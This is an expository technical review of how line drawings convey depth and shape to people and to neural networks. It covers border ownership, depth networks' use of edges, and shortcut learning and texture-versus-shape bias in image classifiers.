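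When the disc is in front, the left half of its outline separates it from the square. The disc ends at that curve, while the square seems to continue behind it, so the curve belongs to the disc. This relation is called border ownership. Viewers can infer it from the two points where the outlines meet, because the square's side stops at the circle and forms a T. When the square is in front, the circle stops at the square's side instead. If the artist draws both outlines in full, the lines cross in an X, and the picture looks like two wire hoops or two sheets of glass, with neither clearly in front.

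A T-junction shows which of the two shapes is in front, but not how far apart they are. The disc could be a millimetre or a metre in front of the square.

Lines can also show how a surface turns. In a drawing of a solid with flat faces, a line may be a convex edge, like the outer corner of a box, or a concave one, like the corner of a room. It may also be an occluding edge, with the nearer surface on one side or the other. Each line has four possible labels, so three lines that meet in a Y have 4³ = 64 combinations. If exactly three faces meet at every corner of the solid, only five of these are physically possible. A straight edge also keeps the same label along its length, so a choice at one corner restricts the choices at the next.

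Waltz showed in 1975 that a program can use these restrictions to find every consistent way to label a drawing. *How Well Do Line Drawings Depict Shape?* (Cole, Sanik and colleagues, 2009) notes that the results of such programs look reasonable to people, but that nobody knows how human vision solves the problem. Curved objects are harder to label because a line's label can change along its length.

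Converging lines can show relative distance as well as depth order. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and looks along a road 6 metres wide. The road's width in the image is 500 × 6 / Z pixels at a distance of Z metres, so it shrinks from 300 pixels at 10 metres to 150 at 20 metres and 60 at 50 metres. The two edges meet at the vanishing point. A viewer can infer relative distances from this narrowing only by assuming that the sides of the road are parallel, because the same two lines could also depict a triangle painted on a wall.

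### How accurately people see shape in drawings

Cole and colleagues measured the shapes people see in pictures of the 12 objects from the earlier study of where artists draw lines. They placed a small disc with a pin through it over each picture, and viewers turned the disc until it seemed to lie flat on the object's surface. The error was the angle between the pin and a line perpendicular to the true surface at that point. The 560 viewers set the disc a total of about 275,000 times.

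A picture leaves some of an object's shape undetermined, since a shallow relief and a deep one can look the same from the front. The researchers therefore allowed for an overall stretch or tilt in what each person saw. If f(x, y) is the depth of the surface at a point in the picture, they replaced it with

λf(x, y) + µx + νy

and chose the values of λ, µ and ν that brought that person's settings closest to the true shape. The table shows the average errors that remained.

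| | Shaded image | Artist's drawing | Computer drawing with ridges and valleys | Occluding contours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 objects | 21° | 28° | 27° | 32° |
| Cube with a hole | 12° | 18° | 14° | 26° |
| Flange (a machine part) | 21° | 26° | 22° | 32° |
| Screwdriver | 20° | 25° | 29° | 34° |
| Vertebra | 24° | 38° | 35° | 42° |

Random settings would give an error of 42° after the same correction, and pointing every pin straight at the viewer would give 40°. People therefore saw a good deal of shape in most of the drawings, but less when the drawings had only occluding contours. For the vertebra, people's settings were no more accurate than random ones when they saw only those contours. Inner lines made a large difference for the cube, whose flat faces meet at sharp edges.

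Viewers agreed with one another even when they were wrong. In every style, their settings were on average only 16° or 17° from the typical setting for the same point. A model that reconstructed the true vertebra from a line drawing would be more accurate than people, but its reconstruction wouldn't match the shape they perceive. A comparison with people should therefore check whether a model makes the same errors.

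Viewers made some errors because they misread the type of line. On the neck of the flange, they often took two suggestive contours for a ridge and a valley, but on a folded cloth they interpreted suggestive contours roughly correctly. People therefore don't seem to apply one fixed rule to every inner line, which complicates the idea that they read all such lines as shading.

The disc method has its own limits. A viewer might see the surface correctly but misjudge the disc's angle, and the task measures the slant of a surface, not which of two objects is nearer. The researchers also used only one artist's drawing of each object, chosen as the best.

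Chan, Durand and Isola (2022), in *Learning to generate line drawings that convey geometry and semantics*, tested depth order more directly. They marked two random points on a picture and asked people which was closer to the camera. People chose the right point 70.3% of the time in photographs, 67.6% in line drawings that the researchers' program had made from photographs, and 62.0% in drawings by CycleGAN, an earlier program. The researchers scored the answers against a depth network's estimates, not measured distances, so some answers scored as wrong may have been right. Still, their program's drawings preserved most of the depth order that people could see in the photographs.

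### Telling depth edges from other edges

A network trained on photographs could learn to pick out the edges that mark a step in depth. Ehinger, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Local depth edge detection in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how far this is possible from a small patch around an edge. They used panoramic photographs of 60 outdoor places around Southampton, together with distances measured by a laser scanner. For each edge in the photographs, they calculated

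depth contrast = (far distance − near distance) / (far distance + near distance).

They counted an edge as a depth edge if this value was above 0.1, meaning the far side was at least 22% farther away than the near side. About 13% of the edges qualified. Another 25% had no matching step in distance, and they used these as the non-depth edges. They left out the edges in between, which makes the task easier than sorting every edge in a scene.

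A small CNN was trained on 200,000 patches, half of them centred on depth edges, and tested on scenes it hadn't seen. It was right 83% of the time with patches 8 pixels wide and 86% with patches 32 pixels wide, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the useful information was very close to the edge. Eight people who judged some of the same patches did worse than the network at every size, but they had only a short practice session, and the patches had lower contrast and resolution than the real scenes.

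The network's success depended partly on colour. Its accuracy fell when the researchers converted the patches to grey, especially the smallest ones, and it fell by about five points when they rotated every patch to make the edge vertical. They also tested how well a simple classifier could do with one cue at a time:

| Cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Height of the edge in the scene | 78% |
| Blue–yellow contrast | 72% |
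| Brightness contrast across the edge | 66% |
| Angle of the edge | 50% |

Height helps because most depth edges outdoors are near or above the horizon. The network didn't receive the height but could partly infer it from cues such as the colour of leaves. It tended to label dense foliage as depth, while people more often gave that label to high-contrast textures on the ground.

A black pen line lacks most of these cues because it has no colour and its two sides are equally bright. It still has an angle, but angle alone was useless in this test. A network that distinguishes depth edges in photographs by local colour and contrast would therefore have little information in a drawing, unless it could also use junctions and the arrangement of longer contours. This CNN was trained on patches labelled as depth or non-depth, so its accuracy doesn't show whether networks trained to produce whole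 depth maps make the same distinction.

### Which edges depth networks use

In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, one network selected the pixels that a depth-estimation network needed and replaced the rest with the image's average colour. Training penalised the selecting network for changing the depth map and for keeping many pixels. With 36% of the pixels left, one CNN's error on indoor scenes rose from 0.555 to 0.758, so it could still estimate depth, but less accurately.

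The second network sometimes kept weaker edges and dropped stronger ones. In one room, it dropped the strong edge along the bottom of a cabinet and kept a fainter border between the cabinet and the wall. In a road scene, it kept a guard rail and dropped the white line painted on the road. A network that used edges as evidence of layout would make choices like these, since a painted line is only a surface marking. But the researchers found these cases by looking through examples, and didn't measure how often the method kept depth edges and dropped markings.

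When they kept the pixels along all the edges in a photograph instead of those the second network had chosen, the depth maps were less accurate. This comparison favoured the chosen pixels, because the second network had learned to select whatever suited that depth network. The edge version also wasn't a line drawing, since it kept the photograph's colours along each edge. The depth networks also used the insides of small objects and, on roads, the area around the vanishing point. An edge map may leave out much of both.

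van Dijk and de Croon offer an explanation for the importance of a car's bottom edge to MonoDepth. If an object stands on flat ground, its distance is

Z = fY / y,

where f is the camera's focal length, Y is the camera's height above the ground and y is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the image. An object that touches the ground twice as far below the horizon is half as far away. A network could instead use Z = fH / h, where H is the object's real height and h its height in the image, but it would first have to know how tall the object is.

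To find out how MonoDepth estimates distance, the researchers pasted cars into street photographs. When they changed only a car's position, MonoDepth still estimated its distance, though slightly too high. When they changed only the car's size, the estimate stayed the same. MonoDepth also detected two triangles pasted onto the road, one plain black and one with a car's texture, and seemed to place each according to its lowest point. A car's bottom edge matters because it marks the car's lowest point.

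MonoDepth detected the fridge only after the researchers had added a shadow, and even then the fridge appeared in the depth map only up to the gap between its two doors. MonoDepth seems to have treated that horizontal edge as the top of the fridge, although the surface continues above it, which suggests that it could mistake an edge on a surface for the end of an object. This comes close to evidential use, because an edge marked the limit of a region of predicted depth. But nobody removed the gap to see whether the rest of the fridge would appear.

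Another of their tests filled each object in a photograph with a flat colour, making the picture look more like a coloured-in drawing. MonoDepth's distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 84% of pixels in ordinary photographs, 71% with bright, unrealistic colours, and 69% with each class of object in its average colour. The contrast between neighbouring regions may matter more than realistic colour. However, position in the picture is a strong cue to distance on a flat road, and part of the remaining accuracy could come from that.

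### What newer models encode about occlusion and perspective

Newer models learn from far more varied images than MonoDepth, which learned only from street scenes. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested what 20 of these newer models encode about six depth cues. For occlusion, they averaged a model's activations over the visible part of an object and trained a small network to judge from the averages whether something else partly hid the object. For perspective, they trained a similar network to find the vanishing point of an outdoor scene from the model's activations.

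Depth Anything V2, a depth network, had the best average over the six cues, and CLIP had the worst. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were both in the top five, although neither was trained on measured depths. Models that did well on the cues also tended to be better at estimating depth.

These tests measure what information a model encodes. A readout could detect occlusion from a car's missing wheels, without using the T-junctions where the car's outline stops. Danier and colleagues suggest that the occlusion task depends on knowing what the whole object looks like, and models' scores on it were more closely related to their object-naming scores than their scores on most other cues were. The task also tests only whether an object is partly hidden, not which side a given contour belongs to.

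The researchers trained DINOv2 further on all six tasks to test whether a better representation of the cues would improve depth estimates. On indoor scenes, a linear readout of depth was 87.8% accurate with the original activations, 87.1% with the new ones, and 88.5% with both combined. This small gain can't be attributed to occlusion or perspective in particular.

Some recent models also do well at judging solid shape. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested whether people and models could find the different object among three images, two of which showed the same object from different angles. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 79 and VGGT, a transformer trained to predict depth and camera position from several views of a scene, scored 83. DINOv2 scored 29. The objects included invented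 shapes, so VGGT couldn't have relied on naming them. This experiment can't separate the contribution of contours from that of shading. Redrawing the same objects in lines would test whether VGGT's ability extends to drawings.

### Depth networks given drawings

Hertzmann informally tested a depth network trained on photographs and film. It produced plausible depth maps mainly for street scenes and some interiors, and the best were comparable to its usual results on photographs.

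The trial included no measurements, and the results for streets may have been good for a reason largely unrelated to the lines. In most pictures of streets, the bottom of the image is near and the middle is far away. A network that had learned this pattern could produce a plausible depth map while making little use of the lines. Turning the drawings upside down, or rearranging the same amount of ink at random, would help show how much the lines contributed. Converging lines could also have helped, and a drawing with the same layout but parallel lines would test that.

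Chan and colleagues did get a network to estimate depth from drawings, but they trained it in a way that can't show what a network learns from photographs alone. Their aim was to make better drawings. The system worked as follows:

1. A depth network estimated the depth of each training photograph.
2. A generator turned the photograph into a line drawing.
3. An image classifier trained on ImageNet converted the drawing into a set of internal activations.
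4. A decoder estimated depth from those activations.
5. Training adjusted the generator to bring the decoder's estimate closer to the estimate from the photograph.

The decoder first learned to estimate depth from the activations for photographs, and the researchers then continued to train it along with the generator. If it had stayed fixed after the first stage, its success on drawings by human artists would have been good evidence of transfer. Instead, the decoder could learn how lines in the drawings related to depth, while the generator learned to draw lines that the decoder could use. The two might even have come to encode depth in faint marks. The researchers knew of this risk and used the classifier's activations to reduce it, since these respond to features that photographs and drawings share.

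They ruled out using the original depth network on drawings because the two kinds of picture differ too much. They report no score for that network on drawings, so their decision doesn't contradict Hertzmann's few successes.

Their system still provides a hint about which lines are useful. In a style with few lines, training for depth added occluding contours, and people preferred the resulting drawings to those made without it 92% of the time. In a denser, anime-like style, people had no clear preference. In drawings with few lines, then, lines at occluding contours apparently helped both the decoder and people. But the training also added some texture, and people were choosing the drawing that best depicted the photograph, not the one with the clearest depth.

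More recently, *Reconstruction of a 3D wireframe from a single line drawing* (2026) tested Depth Anything V2, without further training, on 2,016 new line drawings of 504 computer-designed objects. The paper measured the average error in predicted depth along the lines as a share of each object's depth range.

| | Average error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth, used as a baseline | 22.1% | 50% |
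| Depth Anything V2 | 17.2% | 65% |
| Best network trained on these drawings | 5.3% | 96% |

Depth Anything V2 did somewhat better than the baseline but closed less than a third of the gap to the best trained network. It also failed visibly on a simple rectangular block. The model estimates relative depth, and its error depends on how its output is scaled, so the comparison doesn't only measure how well it uses lines.

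The drawings were also unusually ambiguous. They had no shading or background, and no perspective, so parallel edges never converged. A wire cube drawn this way can depict either of two solids, one the front-to-back reversal of the other. The researchers therefore compared each prediction with both the true depths and the reversed ones, and kept the better score. This is fair for ambiguous drawings, but a network that reversed the depth order of every part could still score perfectly, so the test can't show whether Depth Anything V2 uses lines to decide what is in front.

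Ambiguity can also make a depth map look flat. If two equally likely interpretations put a corner of the cube at depths of +1 and −1, a network trained to minimise its average squared error does best by predicting 0. When the researchers trained an ordinary network to give one answer per drawing, it produced the average of the possible shapes, so they had to use a network that generates one possible shape at a time. A flat depth map from an ambiguous drawing is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use the lines.

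Training on photographs did help once the networks were also trained on drawings. The researchers trained two networks of the same size on the same million drawings. One used a transformer that started with random weights, and its average error was 10.0%. The other started with DINOv2's weights, learned from photographs, and its average error was 6.9%. DINOv2 had evidently learned features that are useful for lines, although it needed further training to relate them to depth in drawings. Depth Anything V2 is built on DINOv2, so it may have features that would help with drawings but that its depth estimates don't fully use.

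### Changing only the lines where two shapes overlap

None of these experiments on drawings changed a line to imply a different depth order and then checked whether the depth map changed to match. The edits to photographs given to MonoDepth came closest, but they concerned where objects touch the ground and how far they extend, and didn't test border ownership.

The square and circle would allow a direct test, because only the lines around the overlap change between versions. The part of the square outside the circle, the part of the circle outside the square, and the overlap all stay in the same place.

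| Lines drawn at the overlap | Order the drawing implies | Depth the overlap should have |
|---|---|---|
| The circle's curve | Circle in front | Same as the rest of the circle |
| The square's side | Square in front | Same as the rest of the square |
| Both | Unclear | Either |
| Neither | None, since the two form a single outline | Same as both |

Plain shapes are better for this than a cat and a fence, because a network can't rely on which of them usually stands in front. It might still treat the shape lower on the page as nearer, or treat round things as nearer than square ones. To separate such habits from the effect of the lines, researchers could subtract the square's predicted nearness from the circle's, using only the regions outside the overlap. If the result is a when the lines put the circle in front and b when they put the square in front, then

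effect of the lines = (a − b) / 2 and constant preference = (a + b) / 2.

Suppose a network gives a = 0.06 and b = 0.04. It puts the circle in front both times because it has a constant bias of 0.05 toward the circle, and the lines shift its output by only 0.01 either way. If it gives 0.03 and −0.03 instead, the order follows the lines completely. The depth map could be almost flat in both cases, but a small difference would still be informative if its direction held across many drawings.

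The drawings would have to vary in size, position and line width, and the shapes should swap sides and heights. The versions also differ in their amount of ink, because the half-circle at the overlap is about 12.6 cm long and the missing part of the square's side is only 8 cm. Two squares of the same size, offset diagonally, would remove this difference, because each hides an equal length of the other's outline.

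A network might fail on the drawings because it can't judge which of two plain shapes is in front in any picture. Researchers could check this with photographs of a cardboard disc and square in the same positions, lit so that neither casts a visible shadow on the other. If the network gets the order right in the photographs but wrong in the drawings, it can use the overlap of real surfaces but not the lines that represent it. To test whether this ability transfers from photographs to drawings, they would also need a network trained without drawings.

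## Shortcut learning and training that makes networks use contours

A network trained on photographs may fail on drawings because it never needed contours to do well in training. On this view it learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but fails when conditions change. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a network for giving the right label, whatever cue it uses.
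2. In photographs, texture and small details are often enough to identify the object.
3. Networks learn the easiest cue that works, and texture is easier than overall shape.
4. Nothing therefore forces the network to use whole contours, so it fails on pictures that contain little else.

The usual training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right label, and each training step pushes that label's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.1 for a photograph of a goat, the push is 0.9. Once the network has learned to recognise the coat and p has risen to 0.98, the push is 0.02. The push to learn the goat's outline as well is then 45 times weaker than at the start, though it never disappears.

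### Whether photographs can do without whole contours

Evidence for the second step comes from BagNets, CNNs whose units each cover only a small square of the image. Geirhos and colleagues compared them with ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on stylised ones, in which a program had replaced each object's surface with the style of a random painting. The table shows how often each network's top five labels included the right one when it was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

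| Largest square each unit covers | Ordinary photographs | Stylised photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70% | 10% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80% | 29% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86% | 49% |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 93% | 79% |

Networks clearly don't need whole contours to classify most ordinary photographs. It is less clear that texture alone is enough, because a 33-by-33-pixel square can contain an eye or the corner of a handle. ResNet-50's higher accuracy on these photographs also shows that larger features help somewhat.

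The third step is the weakest. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. They trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. Both designs learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less data and in less time. Letters are much simpler shapes than animals, but CNNs evidently have no general difficulty with overall shape.

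Part of the preference for texture comes from random cropping, in which researchers usually cut a random piece out of each training photograph and enlarge it to add variety. The piece may cover as little as 8% of the picture's area, or about 28% of its width if the piece is square. A piece that small can show plenty of an animal's fur but rarely its whole outline. Standard training therefore often removes whole contours, as well as failing to reward networks for using them. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy on photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

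A CNN trained on photographs can still learn useful features of shape, even if it gives them too little weight. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) kept all the filters of such a network fixed and used stylised images to adjust only the numbers that scale and shift the filters' outputs. The network then classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63.

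### When texture is a shortcut

Some cues are clearly shortcuts because they have no real connection with the object. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) report in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* that about a fifth of the horse photographs in one well-known collection carried a source tag, and that models used the tag to recognise horses.

A dog's coat is part of the animal, and because many breeds have similar outlines, a network that ignored coats would lose useful evidence. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared two versions of ResNeXt-50, a CNN, on photographs of dog breeds. The standard version was right 71.5% of the time, while a version with more widely spaced filters, which was better at sketches and silhouettes, was right only 45.0% of the time. Texture may not explain the whole loss, because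 the wider filters may also have missed small details of shape.

Whether texture counts as a shortcut depends on the pictures the network must classify. Relying on fur makes sense for classifying photographs of dogs but doesn't help with pencil outlines of them. Edges can be shortcuts too. For example, MonoDepth detected a pasted object only after it had a dark shadow underneath.

### Frequency shortcuts in ImageNet models

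Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, angle and strength. Widely spaced stripes (low frequencies) make up broad areas of light and dark, and closely spaced ones (high frequencies) make up fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

Wang and colleagues searched for such sets in four networks trained on ImageNet:

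1. They divided the range of frequencies into blocks, kept a random 60% of the blocks, and removed the rest from a sample of images.
2. They measured the network's loss on each class and repeated this with hundreds of other random selections.
3. They kept the best selections for each class and searched within them, using smaller blocks.
4. After six rounds, about 0.6⁶, or 5%, of the frequencies remained.

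They then filtered test images in the same way and counted the classes that the network could still recognise.

| Network | Classes (of 1,000) with over 10% of filtered images recognised | Over 50% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT, a compact transformer | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Weak frequency shortcuts are common, but very strong ones are rare. The strongest in ResNet-18 was for window screens. The network recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures of them and 94% of the filtered ones. This may be because the filter makes almost anything look like mesh, in which case the network might also answer "window screen" for filtered pictures of other things. The percentages would not show those errors, because they count only pictures of window screens.

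Networks generally recognised classes with shortcuts better than other classes in ordinary photographs and in photographs damaged by noise, blur or simulated weather. On ImageNet-Sketch, they recognised the two groups about equally well. On ImageNet-R, which has cartoons, paintings and toys from 200 classes, they recognised the shortcut classes less well than the others. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to most of the shortcuts matching texture, which damaged photographs largely keep but drawings do not.

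These comparisons are between classes, so they don't show that the shortcuts caused the losses. The network would lose more accuracy on drawings of classes with a distinctive surface even if it had learned their contours as well as those of other classes. A better test would be to remove a class's shortcut frequencies from its training photographs, retrain the network, and check whether it recognised more sketches of that class.

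A network that uses shortcuts can also learn other cues. CCT had the most shortcut classes, yet it classified 58% of damaged photographs correctly, compared with 49% for ResNet-50. The two were almost equally accurate on undamaged photographs. A frequency shortcut doesn't have to consist of texture, either. In a smaller collection of photographs, the frequencies that were enough to recognise aeroplanes formed strips that matched lines in the pictures.

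### Changing the training images

If networks neglect contours because texture predicts the label, making texture useless should help. Geirhos and colleagues did this with the stylised photographs, using 79,434 paintings as sources of style. For each filter of a trained CNN, the program changes the output x at every position to

σₛ (x − μ) / σ + μₛ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's output across the photograph, and μₛ and σₛ are the same quantities for the painting. A decoder network turns the result back into a picture. The formula changes how strong and how varied a filter's responses are, but the places where they are highest stay the same, so most contours survive. As the style is random, it says nothing about the label.

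A ResNet-50 trained only on these images strongly favoured shape, but its first choice was right for just 60% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76% after standard training. Training on both kinds of image raised this to 75%. In *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026), a ResNet-34 correctly named 23.7% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch after standard training and 30.8% after training on both ordinary and stylised photographs. Stylised training helped VGG-16 much more on the 42 drawings in an earlier section, but those were scored far more leniently.

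Hermann and colleagues looked for a less artificial method. They blurred the training photographs, distorted their colours and added noise, and they stopped using small crops. The table shows a ResNet-50 with these training changes added one at a time.

| Training | Shape bias | Shapes named in cue-conflict images | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 28.1% |
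| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 29.8% |
| + pieces of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.9% |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion alone accounts for two-thirds of the largest gain in accuracy on drawings, so part of the network's trouble with black-and-white pictures was apparently that it depended on colour. From the fourth row to the last, the share of shapes it named in cue-conflict images almost doubled, while its accuracy on drawings rose by less than one point. Its shape bias therefore rose because it named more shapes, not only because it named fewer textures. But whatever it had learned about the shapes of coloured, shaded objects gave little further help with line drawings.

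### Wider pooling

Sawada and colleagues tried to increase networks' use of shape without retraining the filters. They spaced out the positions that max pooling compares, so a three-by-three window still compares nine values but draws them from a five-by-five area. They then trained only the final layer on each of six small datasets.

| | Standard ResNeXt-50 | Wider pooling | Wider filters, retrained on ImageNet |
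|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

According to the abstract, wider pooling consistently improves results on datasets dominated by shape. However, accuracy fell slightly on sketches, which scored highest on the paper's own measure of how much a dataset depends on shape. The drop amounts to about 18 of the 2,000 sketches, so the safest reading is that wider pooling made no difference.

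They also did not run a cue-conflict test, and inferred the shift towards shape from the pattern of gains and losses. The large loss on dogs could also have occurred because the later filters had learned to work with values from the original positions but received different ones. The test of the wider filters was fairer because their weights were trained at the new spacing, and these filters improved accuracy on sketches by three points.

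### Learning from an event camera

An ordinary camera records the brightness of every pixel, but a pixel in an event camera produces a signal only when its brightness changes. A still, even wall therefore produces no signals, while an edge moving across the sensor produces a burst of them. Moving texture also produces signals. Kihara and colleagues used recordings that other researchers had made by showing ImageNet photographs on a monitor in front of an event camera.

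They did not train their network on the recordings directly. A "teacher" network had already learned to classify them, and a "student", ResNet-34, learned from the original colour photographs with the loss

0.8 × (error on the true label) + 1.8 × (mismatch with the teacher's probabilities).

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the label alone. If the recording of a goat looks somewhat like a sheep and nothing like a rug, the student has to give "sheep" some probability and "rug" almost none, even if the goat's coat in the photograph resembles a rug. Kihara and colleagues compared this student with others of the same design.

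| Training of ResNet-34 | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 23.7% | 21% |
| Teacher trained on event recordings | 69.7% | 28.1% | 38% |
| Teacher trained on edge maps | 71.2% | 27.9% | 27% |
| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 72.2% | 30.8% | 43% |
| Photographs with added noise | 74.4% | 25.4% | 26% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 21.3% | 57% |

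The event-camera teacher improved accuracy on drawings, but a teacher trained on computed edge maps improved it just as much, so the gain doesn't require an event camera. Stylised photographs improved accuracy more. Adversarial training produced the highest shape bias and the lowest accuracy on drawings, which is further evidence that shape bias doesn't predict how well a network recognises line drawings.

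Kihara and colleagues conclude that the student relies on the edges that give an object its shape. The edge-map results offer only modest support for this, since the student scored 13.3%, compared with 10.8% for standard training and 25.8% for training with stylised photographs. The student's advantage over the standard network on drawings also shrank to about two points (28.9% compared with 27.0%) when they trained both networks for longer and with more variety. They used one random seed for these networks, so small differences in score mean little.

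### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

Geirhos and colleagues found that training with stylised images also made networks more accurate on most kinds of distorted photograph, and they credited the networks' greater use of shape. Mummadi and colleagues pointed out that stylising photographs both makes texture uninformative and exposes the network to a wide variety of appearances. To separate these effects, they trained copies of ResNet-18, a small CNN, on 20 ImageNet classes with different mixtures of photographs, edge maps and painting styles. They tested the networks on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and frost.

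| Added to ordinary photographs in training | Shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Blends of photographs and stylised edge maps | 22 | 79.0% |

All the networks were about equally accurate on undamaged photographs. Edge maps raised the number of shape answers more than stylised photographs did, but they made the network slightly less robust. Only the standard network gave fewer shape answers than the most robust one. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylistic variety makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They got similar results with three other CNN designs and with 200 classes.

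This refutes the claim that increasing shape bias always makes a network more robust. It doesn't show that using shape never helps, because networks trained on edge maps may learn an especially fragile way of using it. Noise creates false edges and blur weakens real ones, so both could harm a network that depends on thin, sharp lines.

Later results mostly support separating the two properties. In Kihara and colleagues' experiments, the student of the edge-map teacher got better at drawings but lost 35.5 points of accuracy under fine-grained noise, compared with 29.6 for the standard network. Another student, whose teacher had learned from the differences between two slightly shifted and recoloured copies of each photograph, lost only 10.7 points but got worse at drawings. Wang and colleagues' finding that texture-like shortcuts go with better accuracy on damaged photographs is also evidence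 against the idea that texture is the fragile cue.

The event teacher's student is the main counterevidence, since it improved on shape bias, drawings and fine-grained noise together. Compared with the standard network, it kept more of its accuracy under heavy JPEG compression, which removes fine texture, and less under heavy pixelation, which breaks contours into steps. Averaging over 15 kinds of damage would hide this pattern. What a network relies on probably affects which kinds of damage reduce its accuracy, even if shape bias is a poor guide to robustness overall.

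### What a network trained on edges has learned

Training on edge maps removes colour and most texture, but the network is still rewarded for using any pattern that predicts the label. In an edge map, a goat's fur may survive as a scatter of short marks, and the network could learn that scattered marks mean "animal". It could also adapt to the look of the strokes that one edge-map program produces.

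Mummadi and colleagues' edge-trained ResNet-18 classified 78% of edge maps correctly, compared with 19% for the network trained only on photographs. But the same program made both the training and test edge maps, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on that program's style of line. The network must have learned more than that style, because it also gave many more shape answers on cue-conflict images, which contain no such strokes. Shuffling the pieces of a photograph also hurt its performance more, which suggests that it used larger arrangements. That evidence is weaker, because the false borders created by shuffling might especially disrupt a network trained on edges.

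A test that separates the two possibilities needs to vary the strokes and the causes of the lines independently. Researchers could render computer-made scenes, where they know whether each edge comes from an object's boundary, a shadow or a surface marking. They would draw every scene with the familiar strokes and again with strokes of a different width, darkness and wobble. In some versions they would erase part of the objects' contours, and in others the same length of shadow and texture lines. Three invented networks show the possible outcomes:

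| Accuracy | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar strokes, all lines | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Familiar strokes, contours erased | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Familiar strokes, other lines erased | 78% | 60% | 78% |
| New strokes, all lines | 76% | 30% | 30% |
| New strokes, contours erased | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| New strokes, other lines erased | 74% | 25% | 29% |

A depends on object contours, whatever the strokes look like. B depends on familiar strokes and the amount of ink, with no preference for contours. C picks out contours, but only in the drawing style it was trained on.

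Even A might depend on contours only because they predict the label, without treating them as object boundaries. To check this, the researchers could draw two upright lines across a goat's body. If the goat's outline stops at one line and resumes at the other, the strip between them is part of a post in front of the goat. If the outline is unbroken and the two lines end at it, the strip is a stripe on the goat's coat. A linear probe, fitted to photographs of posts and striped animals, could then use the network's activations to classify the strip as part of a post or part of the animal. If the probe's output changed with the junctions between the lines and the outline in both stroke styles, the network would have learned something about what edges indicate. If it changed only with the familiar strokes, the network's learning would still be tied to the style of its training images.
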